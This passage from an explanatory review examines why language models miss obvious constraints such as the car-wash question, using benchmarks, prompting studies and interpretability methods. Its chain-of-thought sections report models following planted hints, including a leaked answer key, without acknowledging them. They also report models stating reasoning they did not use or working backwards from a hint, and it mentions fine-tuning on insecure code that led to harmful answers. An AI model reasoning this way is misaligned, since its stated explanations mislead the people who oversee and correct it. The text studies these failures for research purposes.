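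DFR is a sensible first attempt when the network is pre-trained and each group has dozens of exceptions, because it is quick and has few settings. However, it depends on the network having already learned the core feature. Retraining only the last layer with PEEL's edits gave a worst-group accuracy of 95.7% on Alavi's bird photographs, where the network was pre-trained, but 19.0% on the pictures of cats and dogs, where it was not. Retraining the whole cat-and-dog network gave 71.3%.

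CFKD has the best results so far when exceptions are very rare, but it needs a generator that can alter the relevant features and an expert who can reliably judge the altered pictures. If either is missing, a developer would do better to look for new data in which the spurious feature and the class are not correlated.

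## Why do language models miss obvious facts?

In the car-wash question, a tester can separately vary the distance and whether the trip requires the car, much as researchers vary the background and the bird in a photograph.

### One question and 53 models

A Mastodon user posted the question on 15 February 2026. Four days later, Wunderlich published the results of a test that asked 53 models to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. Only 11 chose "drive", the correct answer. He then asked every model ten more times. Five were right every time, 15 some of the time, and 33 never.

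Some of the right answers were based on reasons unrelated to the car. Sonar, a model from the search company Perplexity, chose "drive" on the first attempt because walking burns calories and producing food causes pollution. It gave the same argument in all ten repeats but concluded each time that the user should walk. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite was right ten times out of ten, while the larger and newer Gemini 2.5 Pro was right four times. A model can therefore pass this test without considering the car, and its answers to this one question cannot show whether it did.

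The human comparison, in which 71.5% of 10,000 people chose "drive", is also hard to interpret. It could mean that 57% of participants pressed a button at random while the rest read the question properly and chose "drive", or that most participants read it properly and many made the same mistake as the models. Opper, which published the test, also sells access to language models and used the post to promote a product for improving their answers.

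### Does the need for the car decide the answer?

In *The Model Says Walk*, Li and colleagues varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres for seven models with downloadable weights. They did not let the models write anything. They added a marker for the final answer after the question and read off the probability of each possible next word. The score was

log(probability of "walk") − log(probability of "drive")

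which is positive when the model favours walking. They did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where the car isn't needed and walking makes sense only if the shop is near.

In all seven models, the car-wash score fell with distance much as the coffee-shop score did, but from a lower starting point. This is the pattern expected if the need for the car is only one consideration among several. If that need determined the answer, the car-wash score would be negative at every distance.

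| Model | Score for coffee, 10 m | Score for car wash, 10 m | Difference | Shortest tested distance at which it favoured driving to the car wash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 26.7 | 12.8 | −13.9 | 1 km |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.8 | 5.0 | −8.8 | 200 m |
| Qwen3-14B | 17.8 | 11.8 | −6.0 | 500 m |
| Qwen3-32B | 8.4 | 4.9 | −3.5 | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 6.1 | 2.4 | −3.7 | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4.6 | 2.7 | −1.9 | 3 km |
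| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.9 | −2.1 | −3.0 | 10 m |

GPT-OSS-120B was the only model to favour driving at short distances. At 10 metres, it gave "drive" about eight times the probability of "walk" (e^2.1 ≈ 8). But the need for the car lowered its score by only 3.0, less than for five models that got the question wrong. It was right because it had little preference for walking to begin with, even for coffee 10 metres away. The need for the car lowered Qwen3-4B's score far more, but not enough to overcome its preference for walking.

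Other tests confirm that GPT-OSS-120B did not reliably understand the problem. When it had to write out a reason in Wunderlich's test, it was right once in ten attempts.

Li and colleagues report that the two curves had a correlation of at least 0.80 in every model, and also when they replaced the car wash with a petrol station or a tyre shop. The correlations alone are weak evidence, since any two curves that fall with distance will correlate. The effect of distance on the car-wash score is more telling, because the car has to be at the car wash however far away it is. In six models, the score changed from favouring walking to favouring driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

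The researchers also tried occlusion, replacing either the distance or the purpose of the trip in the question. Replacing the distance moved every model towards "drive". Replacing the purpose usually had a smaller effect, raising the score in some cases and lowering it in others. This suggests that the distance mattered more, but how much more depended on the replacement. For Qwen3.5-27B, the effect of the distance was 9.2 times that of the purpose when the new phrases contradicted the old ones, but only 1.2 times when they were merely vague. The vague phrase for the distance, "not far from my home", still suggests a short walk, while the contradictory one put the car wash 100 kilometres away. Li and colleagues therefore treat the occlusion results as qualitative and base their conclusions on the distance curves.

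### Scoring questions in pairs

A model that always recommends driving would get the car-wash question right. To detect this, a tester has to ask a second question in which driving is unnecessary, such as whether to walk or drive to the car wash to buy a gift card.

Li and colleagues built CORE-100, a set of 100 scenarios, on this principle. Each has a version in which a hidden constraint applies and a nearly identical version in which it doesn't. In one scenario, for example, changing a couch to a lamp removes the need for a vehicle. They call the action that the constraint requires the constraint-heavy action, and they define selectivity as

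(rate of choosing this action when the constraint applies) − (rate of choosing it when the constraint is removed)

Claude Opus 4.6 chose the constraint-heavy action in 100% of trials when the constraint applied and in 18% when it didn't, so its selectivity is 1.00 − 0.18 = 0.82. Human raters chose it in 96% and 10% of trials, so their selectivity is 0.86, or 0.87 with the unrounded figures. Claude Opus 4.6 beat the raters on trials where the constraint applied, the half of the test that most benchmarks use, but had lower selectivity.

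| | Constraint applies | Constraint removed | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| A model that always chooses the constraint-heavy action | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

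Of the ten models, only DeepSeek V4 Pro exceeded the raters in selectivity. The margin is too small to mean much, since the model's 95% confidence interval runs from 0.82 to 0.92. All ten models applied an absent constraint more often than they missed a real one.

Selectivity counts these two errors equally, although their consequences differ. Someone who drives to the car wash for a gift card still gets the card, but someone who walks there to have the car washed has wasted the trip. A company deploying an assistant might reasonably care more about the second error. Selectivity is more useful for testing whether a model's answer depends on the constraint at all.

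The missed constraints were mostly of the car-wash type, in which an object has to be at the destination. When the constraint applied, the ten models answered correctly in 73% of trials of this type and in 92% to 100% of trials of each of the other four. GPT-5.4 was right in 47% of these car-wash trials and Llama 4 Scout in 28%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were right every time. GPT-OSS-120B, the model that had answered correctly in the distance test, was right in 48%.

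These results are from July 2026, five months after the question spread online. Li and colleagues note that models may have seen the question in training, which could raise their scores when the constraint applies. The paired versions partly correct for this, because a model that has only memorised "drive" will also give that answer when walking is better.

### Other questions that should be easy

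*BrainBench*, from March 2026, covers a wider range of errors with 100 questions in 20 categories. One question is whether someone whose internet has failed should search the web for help or phone the provider. The best of eight models, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, was right 80.3% of the time, and GPT-4o was right 39.7%. The models averaged 40% on questions of the car-wash type, one of the two hardest categories.

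The benchmark has no formal human baseline, so it does not show that people would find all the questions easy. Its category scores are also imprecise. The method description lists ten attempts per question but only 300 answers per model, which is three attempts at each of the 100 questions. If the 300 figure is correct, a category score is based on 15 answers to five questions.

Wu and colleagues studied what they call salience bias, in which a model uses prominent details such as prices and distances but misses a condition that the task depends on. In every question in SaliTrap, their July 2026 benchmark, a user asks for help with something impossible. In one, the user wants to carry 300 kilograms of sand in an open funnel and asks how many trips it will take. In another, the user plans to study the day after tomorrow to raise their mark on an exam whose results are already out.

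Claude Opus 4.7 did best, identifying the problem and declining to plan around it in 54.8% of 1,145 cases. Eight of the 12 models did so in under 30% of cases. The researchers had selected questions that models tend to get wrong, so low scores were to be expected.

Wu and colleagues report that GLM-5.1 complied 86.2% of the time after recognising that a task was impossible, but this figure leaves out the cases in which it recognised this and declined. With those cases included, it still complied more often than it declined, but by a much smaller margin. It recognised the problem and complied in 44.0% of all cases, and recognised it and declined in 27.1%.

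Models also did worse on questions with more numbers, but those questions may have been harder in other ways, so this is weak evidence that the numbers caused the failures. Li and colleagues ran a better test on a separate set of questions, varying the strength of the misleading cue within 19 scenarios. Average accuracy across 14 models rose from 70.0% with a strong cue, such as a very short distance, to 76.1% with a medium one and 84.3% with a weak one.

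Whether a model fails can also depend on details that should make no difference. In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) tested models on the Alice in Wonderland problem: Alice has N brothers and M sisters, so how many sisters does her brother have? The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister. The researchers changed only the two numbers, both 7 or less. GPT-4 was almost always right with one pair of numbers and almost always wrong with another, over 60 attempts at each.

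Nezhurina and colleagues checked that the models could handle the separate parts of the problem by keeping its first sentence and changing the question. For instance, they asked how many girls there were in total, which also has the answer M + 1. The models solved these versions consistently. Reasoning models did better on the original problem, but their accuracy still varied strongly with the numbers used. The study covers older models such as o1-mini and DeepSeek R1.

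### Do better prompts help?

The quickest remedy would be an instruction that makes the model consider what the task requires. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* tested several on Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 20 attempts each and the car wash 100 metres away:

| Addition to the question | Right answers |
|---|---|
| None | 0 of 20 |
| An instruction to act as an expert adviser | 0 of 20 |
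| The same, plus facts about the user, including that the car is parked in the driveway | 6 of 20 |
| The adviser instruction, plus an instruction to state the situation, task, action and result in turn | 17 of 20 |
| All of the above | 19 of 20 |

Stating the task seems to have been the important step. With the four-part instruction alone, the model described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 successes, and as getting the person there in the three failures. Once the model has written that the car must get to the car wash, it produces its answer from text that includes the hidden constraint.

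The improvement did not carry over to a longer prompt. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, gave the four-part instruction to the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, which answered correctly in all 100 attempts. Inside a commercial interview-coaching system's prompt of more than 60 lines, the same instruction produced 0 correct answers out of 20 in one version and 6 out of 20 in another. Jo attributes the failures to instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage the model to answer before it reasons. One reply opened by recommending walking and then correctly explained why the car was needed. The explanation is plausible, but the long prompt also told the model to play a job candidate and follow many other rules, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of answering before reasoning.

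Neither study included a case in which walking was the right answer. SaliTrap similarly included no feasible requests. Telling the models to check first whether the task was feasible raised GLM-5.1's score from 25.9% to 57.4% and DeepSeek V4 Pro's from 13.4% to 42.5%, but a model that declared every request impossible would have scored 100%.

Li and colleagues used their paired scenarios to test three instructions on four models: think step by step, list the conditions that must hold, and break the goal into steps. Only one of the 12 combinations improved selectivity statistically significantly after correction for the number of tests. Breaking the goal into steps raised the selectivity of DeepSeek R1, already one of the most selective models, by 0.04. Six of the 12 estimated effects were negative.

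A fourth instruction was to imagine that the most prominent object or place was unavailable. With this instruction, DeepSeek R1 chose the constraint-heavy action 31 percentage points more often in cases where no constraint applied, and its selectivity fell from 0.84 to 0.53. Its accuracy in cases where the constraint did apply barely changed, so an ordinary benchmark would have shown no harm.

A combined score can hide a drop in accuracy on one type of question. On Li and colleagues' earlier, unpaired questions, instructing Llama 4 Scout to list conditions raised the share it got right in all ten attempts from 51.2% to 57.8%. The whole gain came from questions without a constraint. On questions with one, the share fell from 66.9% to 57.0%.

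The researchers tried only one wording of each instruction, so these results count against those particular instructions, not against prompting in general. GPT-5.4 clearly had room to improve, since it missed the constraint in about 8% of trials, but none of the instructions reduced this by more than half a percentage point.

### A shortcut, an ambiguous question or too little thought?

The first possible explanation is that the models rely on a shortcut, using a cue such as the short distance. The distance curves and the rise in accuracy as the cue gets weaker both support this. But distance is not strictly a spurious feature, since it is usually relevant to whether someone should walk. Reliance on distance also can't explain why the same models recommend driving when there is no need for the car. They may also tend to favor the cautious option, and the wording may determine which tendency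 prevails.

Alternatively, the question may be unclear. People rarely ask a question with such an obvious answer, so a listener might assume that the car is already at the car wash, or that the user only wants to go and look. The 71.5% figure is consistent with this, and some of the test questions are debatable. For example, Li and colleagues count driving to the tyre shop with a flat tyre as correct, although their own list of constraints gives driving on a flat tyre as an example of a violated precondition.

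However, ambiguity is unlikely to be the main cause. The human raters largely agreed on the right actions in CORE-100, but the models still failed many of its scenarios. Ambiguity also can't explain the results of Nezhurina and colleagues, because changing the number of brothers and sisters doesn't make the question less clear. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 recommended walking without any added instructions, it corrected itself 95% of the time after being asked how the car would get washed. This suggests that it had not simply assumed the car was already there, though the evidence is weak because the question was leading.

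The third explanation, that models answer too quickly, has mixed support. The distance curves measure answers given without any written reasoning, and the four-part instruction worked by making the model write something first. But more thinking has not reliably helped. In *BrainBench*, extended thinking raised overall accuracy by 3.0 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 3.3 for GPT-5.4, but it seemed to lower accuracy in some categories. GPT-5.4 scored 26.7 points lower on simple physics questions, though that is a difference of only four answers out of 15. In Li and colleagues' tests, "Think step by step" changed selectivity by at most 0.013. They did not vary how long the models reasoned, so much longer reasoning might have a larger effect.

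Accuracy seems to depend more on which facts the model considers than on how long it reasons. When Li and colleagues added a clause that stated the constraint, such as that the couch was too heavy to carry, all ten models chose the right action at least 95% of the time. An irrelevant clause of similar length made almost no difference. The models could therefore use the constraint when it was stated, and most of their mistakes came from failing to supply it themselves.

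The first explanation has the most support, provided that "shortcut" includes giving too much weight to a cue that is usually valid. Lack of thought probably contributes, at least when a model commits to an answer before stating the goal. But all this evidence comes from the models' answers, so it doesn't show whether a model never represents the need for the car or represents it but gives it too little weight.

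## Can looking inside a language model explain and repair its mistakes?

The easiest way to get an explanation of a language model's answer is to have the model write one. Reasoning models write out steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and many other models do so on request. A developer can find the cause of a mistake by reading the chain of thought if it describes what produced the answer. Otherwise, the developer has to examine the model's activations.

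### Does written reasoning report the cause?

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, set four conditions for a faithful chain of thought. Each step must matter enough that replacing it with its opposite would change the answer. The answer must depend only on the steps. The text must include every important cause, though not every calculation. The steps should also be valid reasoning, although Barez and colleagues concede that a model can reason badly and report it accurately. An assistant that recommends walking to the car wash "because it is only 50 metres away" may be accurately reporting bad reasoning.

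Researchers usually test a model's explanation by planting a cue in the prompt and checking whether the explanation mentions it. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) used prompts in which the right answer to every example question was in the same position. As Barez and colleagues recount, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that position for the next question too. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and the written explanations never mentioned the position.

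Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) ran a similar test on reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, adding hints that gave away an answer. When a hint had changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended this test to 12 models with downloadable weights. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions once without a hint and again with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong option. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to that option. This happened in 10,276 cases with the five hints that consisted of added text. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the chain of thought acknowledged relying on the hint.

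| Hint | Cases in which the model acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| Tags in the question contain this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer from the key without authorisation | 79.4% |

Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, with no clear relation to model size. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its earlier result. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a looser definition of acknowledgement and model updates may explain the difference. The measured rate also depends heavily on how acknowledgement is judged. A second procedure, which first searched for telltale words, found acknowledgement of the professor in 97.3% of cases instead of 53.9%. A model can mention the professor and still present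 its answer as the result of its own calculation.

Some of the switches may also have had nothing to do with the hint. A model that is unsure between two options may change its answer after any change to the prompt, and it would then have no influence from the hint to report. Young ran each question without a hint only once, so we can't tell from the study how often this happened.

Users may see even less than these rates suggest. A keyword search found a reference to the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0%. An investigator who reads only the final answer could miss the hint even when it appears in the chain of thought.

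### Incomplete or unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that tests with hints do not distinguish unfaithful reasoning from incomplete reasoning. Any short text leaves out most of what a network computes. In some models, more than half of the chains of thought that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. Models also mentioned hints more often when allowed more computation to generate answers, up to 90% of the time in some settings. Zaman and Srivastava also found that a hint can affect the answer through the written steps without being mentioned in them. For example, it might lead a model to write a different intermediate result, which then determines the answer.

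This is a good reason not to treat every explanation that omits a cause as false. But the omitted cause may be the very shortcut that someone examining the model is trying to find.

Another way to judge an explanation is by whether it helps someone predict what the model will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, took this approach with 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. A model answered a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted its answer about a similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The two patients differed in at most two respects, and both came from real data. The measure is

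(accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

If predictions are right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the score is 0.09 / 0.30 = 30%, meaning the explanations have removed 30% of the errors.

All 18 models scored above zero, from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than those of other models that gave the same answer, even stronger ones. The explanations therefore contain some information about the model that an outsider could not easily infer from its answer.

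But for 5% to 15% of the pairs, depending on the model, all five predictions were wrong even after the predictors had read the explanation. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, and explained that it preferred not to take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. Anyone who had seen only the first answer would probably have accepted the explanation.

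Reading a chain of thought is a sensible first step because it can suggest a cause, which researchers can then test by changing the input. But Barez and colleagues estimate that 217 of 1,000 recent papers on chains of thought rely on the chain as an account of the model's computation, including 14 of 35 papers on medical AI. These figures are approximate because a language model sorted the papers.

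### Why 9.11 seemed larger than 9.8

Researchers can also look for the cause inside the network. For example, *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) uses a model's internal states to flag stated reasoning that doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. To explain a particular mistake, researchers have to identify which parts of the network contributed to it and what those parts represent.

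In 2024, the research organisation Transluce looked inside a language model to explain and repair a well-known error. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 8 billion weights, often answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.8. Choi, Huang and colleagues had trained another model to write a short description of each neuron in Llama, based on the texts that activate that neuron (*Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, 2024). On automated measures, the descriptions were about as good as a human expert's.

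A companion study, *Monitor* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2024), used these descriptions to search for neurons that contributed to the wrong answer. Two groups stood out, one related to Bible verses and the other to dates, especially the attacks of 11 September 2001. These associations could explain the mistake, because verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8, and 11 September comes after 8 September. When the researchers set these neurons' activations to zero, the model gave the right answer, and its accuracy on similar comparisons improved.

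The intervention is better evidence than the descriptions because it shows these neurons affected the answer. But it doesn't prove the model was treating the numbers as verses, because a neuron can respond to several unrelated things and a description may cover only one of them. A model that gives the wrong answer only a slightly higher probability than the right one may also change its answer after many kinds of disturbance, so researchers have to compare the effect with that of switching off other neurons.

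*Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (2025) offers a different explanation for the same error in the same model, hypothesizing that it depends on the format of the prompt. It compares the plain question "Which is bigger: 9.8 or 9.11?" with the same question after the label "Q:", and looks for a repair in the attention heads, the parts of the network that move information between words. An association with Bible verses does not by itself explain why such a label should matter, but the two explanations are compatible if the format changes how strongly that association affects the answer.

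The later study also identifies internal features with names such as "Length confusion" and "Error blocker". These names are based on an assumed explanation of the error. To support that explanation, researchers would have to show that changing the "Length confusion" feature affects comparisons between decimals of different lengths but not between decimals of equal length.

### Sparse autoencoders

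Because one neuron can respond to several things, many researchers use sparse autoencoders to find more specific features. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic design. A second network takes in the activations from one layer of the language model, converts them into a longer list of features, and uses that list to rebuild the activations. Training encourages this network to use only a few features at a time.

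In a common version, the features f and the rebuilt activations â are

f = max(0, Wa + b)

â = Vf + c

where a is the list of original activations, and W, V, b and c are numbers set by training. The training procedure minimises

‖a − â‖² + λ × (the sum of the features)

The first term penalises inaccurate rebuilding. The second penalises using many features, and λ sets the balance between the two.

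The small horse-and-tag network shows why this could help. Its first hidden unit responds to both the horse and the tag, so switching off that unit removes part of the evidence for the horse as well. The hidden values are (0.5, 1) for a horse alone, (1.5, 0) for a tag alone, and (2, 1) for both. A sparse autoencoder could represent these with two features:

- **Horse**, which adds (0.5, 1) to the rebuilt activations.
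- **Tag**, which adds (1.5, 0).

Removing the tag feature from a picture with both a horse and a tag changes the hidden values from (2, 1) to (0.5, 1). The score falls from 2.5 to 1.0, the same as for a horse alone, so the correction removes the tag's influence without weakening the horse's.

This works neatly because the two features match the two causes. In a real model, nobody knows the right list of features in advance. A person or another language model labels each feature after looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. The rebuilt version is also only approximate, so some of the original activations remain unexplained.

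### Attribution graphs

A list of active features does not show how they produced an answer. Attribution graphs are meant to show this for one prompt. The version that Anthropic introduced in 2025 works roughly as follows:

1. Train a substitute for parts of the language model, using sparse features instead of ordinary neurons.
2. Run a prompt and record which features are active. Add correction terms for whatever the substitute fails to reproduce.
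3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes directly to later features and to the answer. The calculation holds the attention pattern fixed, so it doesn't explain why the model attended to those words.
4. Remove the features and connections that contribute least.
5. Label the remaining features and group those with similar roles.
6. Return to the original model, suppress or strengthen a group, and check whether later features and the answer change as the graph predicts.

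Suppose one feature has an activation of 2 and a direct connection of strength 0.3 to a second feature. It contributes 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 to the second feature. Because the substitute model could reproduce the original model's outputs by a different route, researchers need to test this connection by suppressing the first feature in the original model. If the second feature doesn't change, either the graph is wrong or another part of the model has compensated.

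### How a model added 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. For a prompt asking for 36 + 59, the graph showed two sets of features working in parallel. One estimated the size of the sum, using features for cases such as adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. The other worked out the last digit from the fact that a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9 gives a sum ending in 5. Combining the estimate with the last digit gave 95.

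When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. The graph contained no such procedure. The model presumably learned to explain addition from texts that describe carrying, and learned to add separately.

Barez and colleagues treat this as incomplete reasoning because the description leaves out the lookup features. That seems too mild, since the model gave the description after the answer and named a step that the researchers did not find in the computation. Still, the answer was right, and the case shows only that a model's description of a short calculation can be wrong. When a model writes out a long calculation before answering, it can use the written steps.

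In a second example from the same work, the model used something closer to a shortcut. The researchers gave it a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. It wrote out steps that included an intermediate value of 0.8 and ended in 4. The graph of the model's internal computation indicated that it had worked backwards from the hint, choosing 0.8 because that value led to 4. Someone reading only the written steps might instead suspect an error in the trigonometry.

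### Finding the cause may not provide a repair

If a feature causes an error, removing it should prevent the error, but it may also damage correct answers. Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) tested this on sign errors in long calculations in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*. Language models sometimes write one wrong plus or minus sign partway through a calculation but do everything else correctly. In one example, this changed the answer from 83 to 323.

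The researchers collected such errors from five models on two tasks, determinants of 4 × 4 matrices and integration by parts. They replayed each model's solution up to the point where it wrote the sign and measured, layer by layer, how strongly the network favoured plus or minus. In most cases, the preference for the sign the model wrote peaked in the last quarter of the layers.

They then calculated a direction in the activations that represented the choice of minus over plus and subtracted it at the layers that contributed most. The table gives the results for determinants at the highest dose.

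| Model | Minus signs changed in wrong solutions | Correct minus signs changed | Correct plus signs changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 39% | 59% | 10% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 34% | 63% | 79% |
| Phi-4-14B | 3% | 1% | 4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 35% | 95% | 0% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 28% | 42% | 0% |

The direction clearly had a causal effect, since a random direction of the same size changed only 1 of 923 minus signs in wrong solutions across both tasks. But in four of the five models, the intervention changed a larger share of correct minus signs than of those in wrong solutions. It had found a cause of the model writing "minus", but not the cause of the error. Even in the wrong solutions, nine of Llama's 42 changes replaced a sign that had been right.

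Results were better for integration by parts, where the intervention changed 13 of 35 minus signs in Qwen's wrong solutions and none in its correct solutions. In Llama, it changed 21 of 26 minus signs in wrong solutions, but also all 24 correct minus signs. Testing only the wrong solutions would have made the Llama intervention look like a successful repair.

The intervention had little effect on Phi's errors in either task, although they were among the easiest to locate. About 15 of Phi's layers contributed to the choice, so the others could compensate when a few were changed. Phi also strongly favored the written sign. In the median determinant error, the gap between the two signs was 17.8 on a natural-log scale, making the written sign about 54 million times (e^17.8) as likely as the other.

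Agarwal and colleagues also copied average activations between correct and wrong solutions. Activations from correct solutions repaired almost none of the wrong ones, while activations from wrong solutions broke 79 of 107 correct ones in Mistral. A part of the network can therefore cause an error without containing the information needed to correct it.

### Removing gender from a profession classifier

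A repair is more promising when the core and spurious features are separate and a person can tell them apart. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) tested such a case in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses, using the activations of a small language model as it read short biographies. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier could match the labels by using either profession or gender.

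Their method, SHIFT, has four steps:

1. Use a sparse autoencoder to express the language model's activations as features.
2. Estimate how much each feature affects the classifier's answer, and keep the influential ones.
3. Have a person inspect these features and mark those that are irrelevant to the profession.
4. Set the marked features to zero whenever the classifier runs. If desired, retrain the classifier with those features still switched off.

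On test data where gender and profession were unrelated, the original classifier identified the profession correctly about 62% of the time, and its answers matched the person's gender about 87% of the time. Removing the marked features raised accuracy to about 88%, and retraining then raised it to about 93%, the same as for a classifier trained on balanced data. After both steps, worst-group accuracy had risen from about 24% to 89%, slightly below the 92% achieved with balanced data.

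This result is impressive because SHIFT used no biographies of male nurses or female professors, whereas Deep Feature Reweighting needs examples from every group. SHIFT instead relied on a person to decide that gender should not matter. However, the test conditions were favourable. The test involved only two professions and one planted shortcut, and the influential features were few enough for one person to inspect. Most people would also recognise that a feature for "she" or "her" is irrelevant to the difference between a nurse and a professor.

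### Keeping an unwanted feature out of training

Concept ablation fine-tuning applies a similar idea while a model is still learning. Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*. They use either a sparse autoencoder or principal component analysis to look for directions in the model's activations that represent unwanted concepts. During fine-tuning, they remove the part of each activation vector that lies along these directions, as in the first half of P-ClArC. This is meant to stop the model from using those concepts to reduce the loss, so that it has to learn the task in another way.

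The main test involved models fine-tuned to write insecure code. Such training can unexpectedly make a model give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Concept ablation reduced these harmful answers about tenfold without changing the training examples or lowering performance on the coding task.

The method suits developers who can't collect examples of the right behaviour. However, they need to find the unwanted concept before or during fine-tuning, and the directions they remove must not carry information the model needs for other purposes. For example, in the case of the sign errors, a direction for "minus" is easy to find and affects the mistake, but a model trained without it would have trouble with subtraction.

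### Are the features real?

Labels on sparse features can be persuasive even when they give little information about what a model has learned. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to language models with random weights, which had learned nothing from text. An automatic procedure for labelling features and scoring the labels gave similar results for these models and trained ones.

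A sparse autoencoder can find a feature for a particular word even in an untrained network, probably partly because text has patterns of its own and random weights still turn different words into different activations. The label "active on the word 'car'" would be correct for such a feature, but it would not show that the network has learned anything about cars. Similarly, some heatmaps barely change when researchers randomise an image classifier's weights.

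Sparse autoencoders can still be useful. SHIFT improved the classifier's accuracy on new biographies, and a readable label alone cannot explain that improvement. Researchers should therefore judge a feature by what happens when they change it, and compare the result with what they get from a random direction or an untrained model.

Sparse autoencoders also depend on the text used to train them. Lee and colleagues cite a study in which a feature for refusing requests, identified from chat-style text, did not carry over to ordinary web text. The features also vary with the autoencoder's random starting values, so a developer who repeats the analysis may get a different list of features to inspect.

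People can also misjudge a feature, even a stable one. Lee and colleagues illustrate this with a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish, which requires a masculine or feminine form. Suppose that every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that makes the model choose the masculine form might represent "doctor" or "male", and it would be impossible to tell which from the training data. A person who labels it "doctor" would see gender bias and remove it. But if it represents "male", removing it would stop the model from using the masculine form when a sentence states that the doctor is a man.

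Testing a neuron on new cases can show whether it represents "doctor" or "male". If it represents "doctor", it should respond to a female doctor but not to a male baker, and if it represents "male", it should do the reverse. Without such tests, the explanation is ambiguous in the same way that training data is ambiguous about which feature is the core one.

### What would count as good evidence?

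Lee and colleagues argue that explanations could become a way to evaluate models, alongside accuracy on test questions. Two models with the same accuracy may use very different mechanisms, and a good explanation could identify the one that will fail when conditions change. They ask for three kinds of evidence:

- **The claim can be proved wrong.** It must identify a cause and state what an intervention on it should do. A picture of active features does not meet this standard by itself.
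- **The result is reproducible.** The same mechanism should appear when researchers repeat the analysis, and its interpretation should hold on inputs unlike those used to find it.
- **The explanation predicts new behaviour.** It should indicate which untested inputs will cause mistakes, so that researchers can check.

The researchers judge that none of four common families of methods meets all three standards. Sparse autoencoders fail on reproducibility and might meet the other two. Concept bottleneck models, which must base their answers on concepts that experts choose, make claims that can be proved wrong but do poorly on prediction. These ratings are the researchers' own judgements, not measurements, and a careful study could do better than its method usually does.

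The study of sign errors by Agarwal and colleagues comes close. Before looking at the held-out cases, they recorded their predictions, including that Phi would resist the intervention. Of the 29 predictions they scored, 23 were correct. They repeated the analysis on five models, while most studies of this kind examine only one, as Biderman and colleagues note. But Agarwal and colleagues' explanation covers a single type of error, and it predicts the effect of an intervention better than it predicts which calculations will go wrong.

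Researchers could apply the same standards to the car-wash error. They might find a feature that seems to represent the need to have the car at the destination. If the model has this feature but gives it too little weight, strengthening it should change the answer from "walk" to "drive" when the user wants to wash the car, but not when the user only wants to buy a gift card there. If the answer becomes "drive" in both cases, the feature favours driving in general, and researchers still don't know why the model missed the need for the car.
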